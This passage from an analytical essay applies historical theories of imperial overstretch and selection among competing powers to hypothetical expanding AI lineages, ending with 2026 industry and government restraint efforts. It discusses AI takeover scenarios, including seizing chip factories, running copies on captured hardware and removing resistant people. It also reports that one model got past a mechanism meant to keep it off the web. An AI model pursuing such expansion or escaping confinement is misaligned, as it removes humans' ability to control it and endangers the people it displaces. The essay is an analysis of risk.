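The historian Paul Kennedy made the idea famous in 1987 with *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. In Porter's (2015) summary, a great power must divide its wealth between investment, defence and consumption. If it spends too much on defence, its economy weakens, and eventually it can't pay for defence either. Automatic Ballpoint's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* quotes Kennedy's warning that the United States risked "imperial overstretch" because it had inherited military commitments from decades earlier.

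Spain under Philip II is a standard example. He fought almost continuously, and his government stopped paying its short-term debts in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, reconstructed the yearly accounts of Castile, the kingdom that paid for most of his wars:

| | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly revenue, in millions of ducats | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
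| Military spending as a share of revenue | 66% | 39% | 72% |
| Interest and repayments as a share of revenue | 60% | 44% | 49% |
| Total debt, in years of revenue | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The army fighting the Dutch revolt took more than half of Spain's military spending. Outfitting the Armada that sailed against England in 1588 cost about 10 million ducats.

Drelichman and Voth nevertheless reject the usual view that Spain was overstretched. Revenue grew about as fast as debt, and they attribute the defaults to temporary shortages of cash. Britain's debt in 1801 was almost 14 times its revenue, yet Britain went on to defeat Napoleon and build a larger empire than Philip's. On this view, Spain's trouble came from military defeat. They estimate that victory in the Low Countries could have left Philip with debts of 39 million ducats instead of 66 million.

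The paper's own figures are less reassuring for particular decades. In the first and last periods, Castile's debt equaled nearly six years of revenue, but its surpluses at the time could have supported less than four. The paper's estimate of what victory was worth also supports Gilpin's case. By 1596, subduing the Dutch rebels would have saved about 2.5 million ducats a year in military spending but brought in only about half a million in taxes.

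Other critics doubt that military spending deserves so much of the blame. Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) objected that Kennedy ignored welfare spending, which was much larger than military spending in every Western country. Kennedy also expected production to shift away from the Soviet Union and the United States towards Japan and China. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and China rose, but Japan stagnated and the United States remained the strongest power. Gilpin himself noted that military costs had often risen faster than national income in the past, but had not done so in modern times.

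Hui makes the more basic objection that rulers can change the costs of expansion. A well-governed conquest can supply the resources for the next one, as Qin's conquests did after its reforms. Costs therefore tend to rise, but a capable enough state can postpone the rise, and an AI lineage might be able to postpone it much longer.

### Which costs an AI lineage would face

Using force over long distances would become easier, but more so for some kinds of force than others. An AI lineage can send a general to another continent in minutes if suitable hardware is already there, and hacking a computer is hardly more difficult from far away than from nearby. But missiles, robots and fuel still have to travel physically. An AI power might therefore be able to sabotage a distant rival long before it could occupy the rival's territory.

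Slow messages were a serious problem for Philip, who could wait more than a year for an answer from the Philippines. A signal in a fibre-optic cable crosses half the world in about a tenth of a second. Human governments escaped most of this delay when they adopted the telegraph, so on Earth AI has only a small advantage over a modern state in message speed.

As an empire grows, its border becomes cheaper to guard relative to its area, because a round territory with twice the radius has four times the area but only twice the border. The extra expense of expansion comes from supplying distant troops and controlling the people inside. An AI lineage would have no soldiers to feed, but it would need machines to guard its data centres, power plants and chip factories. It would have fewer of these sites than a large empire has towns, but losing one could do much more damage. The power lines between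 them are long and exposed, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

Administration becomes harder as orders pass through more people. If each official supervises ten others, directing 1,000 local officials takes three layers of supervisors, and directing a million takes six. If each layer garbles 5% of the orders it passes on, about 86% reach the 1,000 officials intact, but only 74% reach the million. AI copies could all read the original order. This advantage, like the lower risk from disloyal governors, would be greatest for large empires.

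An AI lineage could borrow to pay for a war, as Philip did, and lenders could refuse it. Fast growth would create a bigger problem, because whatever the lineage spent on holding territory could have gone into growth. If its hardware doubled every year, spending one chip's worth of income on guards would leave it with 32 fewer chips after five years. In an economy growing 3% a year, the loss would be only 1.16 chips. Kennedy's conflict between defence and investment would therefore be most severe while AI was growing fastest, and much milder once growth slowed.

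### Ruling without willing subjects

An AI system could save the most on expansion by running copies of itself on captured hardware, because it would no longer need the conquered population. Philip needed Dutch merchants to keep trading so that he could tax them. Gilpin argues that large empires tend to break up because regions see that they could keep more of their wealth if they left. Successful empires therefore gave local elites a share of the benefits, or tied them to the centre through religion or ideology. An AI system that relied on its own copies would have no such elites to satisfy.

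For now, an AI lineage would still need people to run nearly everything else. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to obtain German coal, many miners and railway workers refused to work for them, and the occupiers had to bring in their own railway staff. An AI lineage that seized a chip factory today would be in a worse position than the occupiers were, because few people know how to run such a factory and the suppliers that maintain its machines could refuse to come.

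Robots that could do this work would take away most of the power of a strike and one of a conqueror's reasons to treat its subjects well. An empire that killed its taxpayers or drove them away lost their taxes, but an AI lineage with enough robots might lose nothing it wanted by doing the same. People could still sabotage power lines, so the lineage would have to guard against them, bargain with them or remove them.

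Defenders could respond by making captured hardware worthless. Retreating armies have often burned crops, but the land usually recovers. The owner of a data centre could erase its models and wreck its chips within minutes. Suppose an attack takes 60 units of resources and the intact data centre is worth 100 to the attacker. The attack is worthwhile unless the defender can destroy half that value first. A restrained lineage could discourage conquest this way if attackers believed it would destroy its own property, and if nobody could trigger the destruction by accident or trickery.

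### Hanson's colonists

On Earth, an AI empire might run out of land before distance made further growth unprofitable. In space, unclaimed territory could last for billions of years. Gilpin notes that states can grow in relative isolation while there is unclaimed territory, and that they clash more often as it runs out. Colonists in space might therefore go a very long time without clashing.

Communication would become slow again over interstellar distances, however. If a colony 1,000 light-years away rebelled, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. No empire could govern such a colony by sending orders. Its founders would have to send governors whose values they expected to last.

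In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, nobody coordinates this expansion. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds towards unclaimed star systems, but most never arrive. The average number that survive is

G = R/(C × A)

where R is the amount of resources the colony has available to launch seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer increases R but delays the next generation. The front moves at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or more.

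Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year, and one seed in 1,000 survives a trip of 10 light-years at half the speed of light. After 10 years it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which about one survives. Each step takes 30 years, including the flight, so the colonists advance at a third of light speed. Colonists who wait one more year get two surviving colonies instead of one at every step, but after 10,000 years they are more than 100 light-years behind.

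The front therefore selects for colonists who use almost all their resources just to barely replace themselves. Selection also favours tough seeds. If halving the risk per light-year raises a seed's chance of survival from one in 1,000 to about one in 32, it is worth putting up to about 32 times as many resources into each seed. In the model, if a seed faces the same risk in every light-year, colonists at the front wait to leave until their colony's growth begins to slow, because until then they do better by continuing to grow.

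Colonists who fall behind face more competition for empty systems. They launch more seeds and stay longer before they leave, but they still hurry to catch up rather than settle and use everything around them. Hanson's winners are therefore very unlike a Roman emperor, who wanted to keep the provinces he took.

Wei Dai questioned whether this pressure for speed would apply beyond the borders between competing regions. If it didn't, their interiors might be left almost untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long but said that a proper answer would need another model. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on enforceable limits before leaving, the original model would no longer apply. Without such limits, its prediction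 about the very front is fairly convincing, but its prediction about who ends up with the territory depends on the assumption that the first seed to land in a system keeps it and nobody can take it by force.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

Gilpin defines the balance between attack and defence in economic terms. Attack has the advantage if conquering a territory takes resources worth less than the territory, and defence has it if conquest takes resources worth more. Suppose capturing a galaxy uses up half as many resources as the galaxy contains. The conqueror then has more resources for the next attack. If capture uses up three times as many resources as the galaxy contains, the conqueror ends up with fewer than it started with. The distance between the galaxies could be the same in both cases, so distance alone doesn't determine whether an empire will keep growing.

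In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would be very unlikely to wipe it out. The war could last for millions or even billions of years and leave both sides permanently poorer.

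Lasers would be the hardest weapon to detect in advance, because the first sign of an attack would be the beam itself. But the attacker would have to aim millions of years ahead. 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on long-term risks, points out that a civilisation could spread out and move at random. A beam wide enough to hit such scattered targets would be too weak to do serious damage.

An attacker could also use projectiles travelling near the speed of light. They carry enormous energy and give little warning, because the light that reveals them travels only slightly faster than they do. If a defender detects one a light-hour away, it has 400 seconds before impact if the projectile is moving at 90% of light speed, and 36 seconds at 99%. A defender would need sensors far outside its settlements, or settlements so small and numerous that losing one hardly mattered.

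An attacker that wants to take territory rather than destroy it has to send ships that can stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that these ships must carry their own braking fuel, which makes them much heavier to launch. If their engines expelled exhaust at a tenth of light speed, about the best that nuclear fusion could give, stopping from half the speed of light would take about 240 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from 90% would take about 2.5 million tonnes. Ships that could brake against the thin gas in space would need less.

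Peaceful colonists have to stop too, but they can send one small seed and let it grow, whereas an invader has to arrive with enough force to defeat a whole civilisation. This difference is the best reason to think that whoever settles a galaxy first could keep it.

The physics is far from settled. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a review of Millidge's essay, finds that several steps in the argument fail, though the main conclusion may still hold. For example, Millidge suggests that a defender could shelter habitats behind a giant black hole, but the black hole's gravity would bend light towards the habitats. The structures that use a star's energy most efficiently may be too large to dodge attacks, so a defender might have to give up some output to be safe. Unknown physics could allow an attacker to destroy a galaxy with far fewer resources, although destroying it wouldn't give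 the attacker anything to use.

Millidge also expects a young civilisation to be much easier to defeat than a mature one. An expansionist lineage might therefore attack its neighbours early, before they had dispersed and built defences. An attacker driven by hatred might accept a loss that one seeking resources would not. Planets are also vulnerable because their orbits are predictable. A lineage that kept people on planets would have to defend them, while a rival made up only of machines could scatter.

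If defence does prove stronger than attack, a restrained lineage could keep whatever it settled, even if a neighbour wanted all of it. Selection for expansion would then act mainly during the race to claim empty space. If attack proves stronger, a lineage that reached a galaxy first would hold it only temporarily, and selection could continue long after the last empty galaxy was claimed.

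## Whether competition would last long enough to select values

Selection among lineages stops once one of them has no competitors left. No state has ever reached that point, so no state's victory has permanently settled which values would have the most influence. Rome never conquered Parthia, and the British Empire, the largest in history, held only about a quarter of the world's land at its height around 1920. Qin conquered all its main rivals, but its empire collapsed within 15 years, and the Han dynasty that followed spent generations fighting the Xiongnu nomads to the north.

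AI might make such a victory possible. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also count if everyone followed it and it told them to favour others who did. A government that ruled only Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

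Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to keep others from catching up, and might then rule permanently. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have organised on ever larger scales, from bands of hunters to nation states. Assadi notes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world, just as no organism has ever included all of life. The trend is therefore stronger evidence for larger competitors than for an end to competition.

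### How long selection takes

Suppose expansionist lineages start with 1% of the world's resources and restrained ones with 99%. Let p be the expansionist share, and let expansionist lineages grow faster by s per year, continuously compounded. After T years, the ratio of the two shares is

p/(1 − p) = (1/99) × e^(sT)

For the expansionist share to reach 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The time required is therefore

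T = ln(9,801)/s ≈ 9.2/s

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 5% | 92 | 184 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 9.2 |

With an advantage of 0.1% a year, expansionist values would take longer to go from rare to dominant among polities than states have existed. If they did so within a thousand years, they must have had an advantage of nearly 1% a year, or spread by imitation as well as growth. They may also have been common from the start, in which case selection contributed less to their dominance.

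The formula assumes that the advantage stays the same and that successors keep their values. If hostile coalitions or value drift reduced the advantage, selection would take longer.

### Whether one power would win first

One power could prevail much sooner than that. Assadi's imagined country, which rises from 15% of world output to 95%, would need about 470 years if it outgrew the rest of the world by one percentage point a year. Suppose most of that growth advantage comes from better technology, and expansionist values add only a tenth of a point. Expansionists would then need 9,200 years to go from controlling 1% of the world's resources to controlling 99%. If they had controlled half at the start, selection would have raised their share to only about 62% by the time the country won.

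If everything happened 50 times faster, the leading country would need just over nine years and selection would take 184, so the expansionist share would still rise only from 50% to 62% before the contest ended. Faster growth shortens both times by the same factor, so it doesn't change which comes first.

The winner might also need only slightly more than half of all usable strength, not 95%, to defeat everyone else combined. At the faster rates, its share would grow from 15% to 50% in about three and a half years.

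An early winner's values would therefore depend mostly on who was ahead when AI began to accelerate. If the leader had got ahead because of its expansionist values, its victory would be a case of selection for expansion, but only one case, and luck can easily decide a single contest.

Very fast growth could also reach the limit of the Sun's energy before selection had changed the mix of lineages much. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. An economy growing at 100% a year, continuously compounded, would need all of it after about 31 years. If expansionist lineages grew at 105% during that time, their share would rise from 1% to only about 4.5%. After that, lineages could gain only by reaching other stars or by taking resources from one another. Conquest might then make selection much faster, or it might produce a singleton.

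Selection could continue inside a singleton too, since its departments, companies or AI lineages might still compete for resources. But the singleton could change which traits win. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function. For example, if expansionist lineages would otherwise grow 5% a year faster, a tax that cancelled that advantage would stop their share from rising. The singleton would have to keep collecting the tax for as long as it wanted this effect, and prevent the taxed lineages from taking it over.

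### Assadi's three conditions

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future," competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent this.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that help their users win but that nobody wants. It might form voluntarily, as national elites gave more power to international bodies. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. But international bodies currently have almost no means of coercion. If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country is seeking a bomb, it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it can't use force. Assadi warns against considering only the institutions that exist today. In AD 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever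 control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

Conquest is the other route to a world government, and it could follow from very uneven growth or a new weapon. Either way, the government would have to last. Assadi notes that a government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life. Competition would then resume among its successors. Assadi also mentions Hanson's concern that a world government might slowly decay without rivals to keep it efficient.

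Coordination could have the same effect without anyone in charge. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have also successfully restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer worldwide.

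These cases are encouraging, but cooperation was easier in them than it would be among AI lineages. The fishers of Alanya could see who was in the wrong spot, and none of them could use one good catch to take over the fishery. An AI lineage that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent lead. Assadi suggests that parties could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, but this would not deter a lineage that expected to win everything. Assadi is also not convinced by writers who expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by sharing their code. Future technology might make deception easier.

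Coordination would also be easier if the parties wanted similar things. One reason to hope for this is that people benefit less from each extra dollar as they become richer, so wealthy parties have less reason to risk a war. Assadi cautions that this is a fact about modern human psychology, which could change. It may never be true of an AI that wants as many resources as possible. Moral views might also converge as people learn more or reflect longer, but philosophers disagree about whether there is any single set of values to converge on.

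A strong defensive advantage could protect groups from competition without any agreement. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could keep their way of life without competing with farmers. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which might protect their inhabitants in a similar way. A group with restrained values could compete hard until it was safe and only then do what it wanted. But Assadi considers it unclear whether advanced technology will favour defence, and a group might not have the patience to wait that long. Safety can also be temporary, as it was for most of the Andaman Islanders.

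Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

If each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of arising when the earlier ones have not, the minimum chance of an evolutionary future is 12.5%. The minimum falls below 1% if all three chances are about 80%, for example, or if one is 97% and the other two are 50%. This calculation is a useful reply to anyone who dismisses the possibility, but it holds only if competition is certain to decide the future when none of the conditions arises. An evolutionary future is less likely if that is not certain, or if humanity dies out or loses power to AI first.

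The calculation also leaves out when a condition arises. Assadi points out elsewhere in the paper that competition can change what people value, so those who later choose the future may choose differently. Suppose expansionist lineages start with 1% of the world's resources and their share grows 5% a year faster than everyone else's. If a world government were founded after 20 years, they would hold less than 3%. If it were founded after a century, they would hold about 60% and would probably dominate it.

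### The dangers of ending competition

Only someone with enough power could prevent one set of values from winning. Carlsmith's main worry about competition is that locust-like values would win, and the remedies he considers include bans on creating such agents and enforced limits on reproduction, military power or space colonisation. He finds these remedies frightening too, and compares them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because he had heard that one of them would overthrow him.

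People who support central control usually imagine a good version of it, but they may get a tyranny or a stagnant monopoly that suppresses anything new. Carlsmith also doubts that complete control is possible. A government would have to foresee new threats and manage its internal conflicts without stopping all growth and learning.

A world government would also lack some protections that competition provides. Bostrom notes that when one of several states adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, other states can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Under a singleton, he notes, the same mistake would affect everyone. Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make the regime safer, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which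 changes are dangerous.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values. He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious. But he thinks the chance of a terrible result is high enough that nobody should simply let the competition run.

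How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends partly on how fast selection works. If expansionist values give a growth advantage of 0.1% a year, compounded continuously, a century of competition raises the ratio of expansionist to restrained resources by only about 10%. That would leave plenty of time to design institutions that can limit their own power. With an advantage of 50% a year, ten years of competition would raise the ratio about 150-fold, and a hurried, imperfect agreement might be better than none. Since nobody has measured this advantage among AI systems, people who agree about the dangers of both competition and tyranny can reasonably disagree about how urgently to act.

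Even a successful attempt to stop competition might come too late or make little difference. Assadi points out that if competition shapes history more than deliberate choice does, we should also doubt our ability to stop it by choosing well. Assadi suggests that coordination may be a more promising goal than world government because it would create less risk of global tyranny.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

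AI companies and the US government made several attempts at restraint in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

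The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of these practices, which had not always worked. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

In December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

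In November, Amodei (2026) made a stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out principles for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three further principles: evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposed law, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

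| Measure | Whom it covers | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delays | Anthropic | Its own decision |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Public promises |
| Amodei's proposed law | Developers of the most advanced AI under US jurisdiction | The government, if Congress passes it |

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. If a lineage that normally grows 100% a year stops growing for six weeks while its rival continues, the rival gains about 12% on it. If restrained lineages did this every year, their share of the world's resources would fall from 99% to 1% in about 80 years. Anthropic's delay is much milder, because the company can keep selling its existing models and continue smaller-scale research. But repeated delays of this kind would select against the caution that led to them.

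A speed limit that applied to everyone would not have this effect. It would also give governments more time, because slower growth would postpone both a decisive victory and any large change in values, while legislatures would still take about as long to pass a law. But the accord covers no Chinese developers, and an American law would apply to few of them. The accord sets no limit on how large a company may grow or on how its customers may use AI against their rivals. It most resembles strong coordination, one of Assadi's three conditions, though so far it is a weak form. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

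If all AI companies slowed down together, the leaders would probably stay in front, and their values would have more influence on whatever came next. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei had acknowledged part of this problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him ranking AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because the companies control large data centres and the most advanced models, and some are in daily contact with many millions of people.
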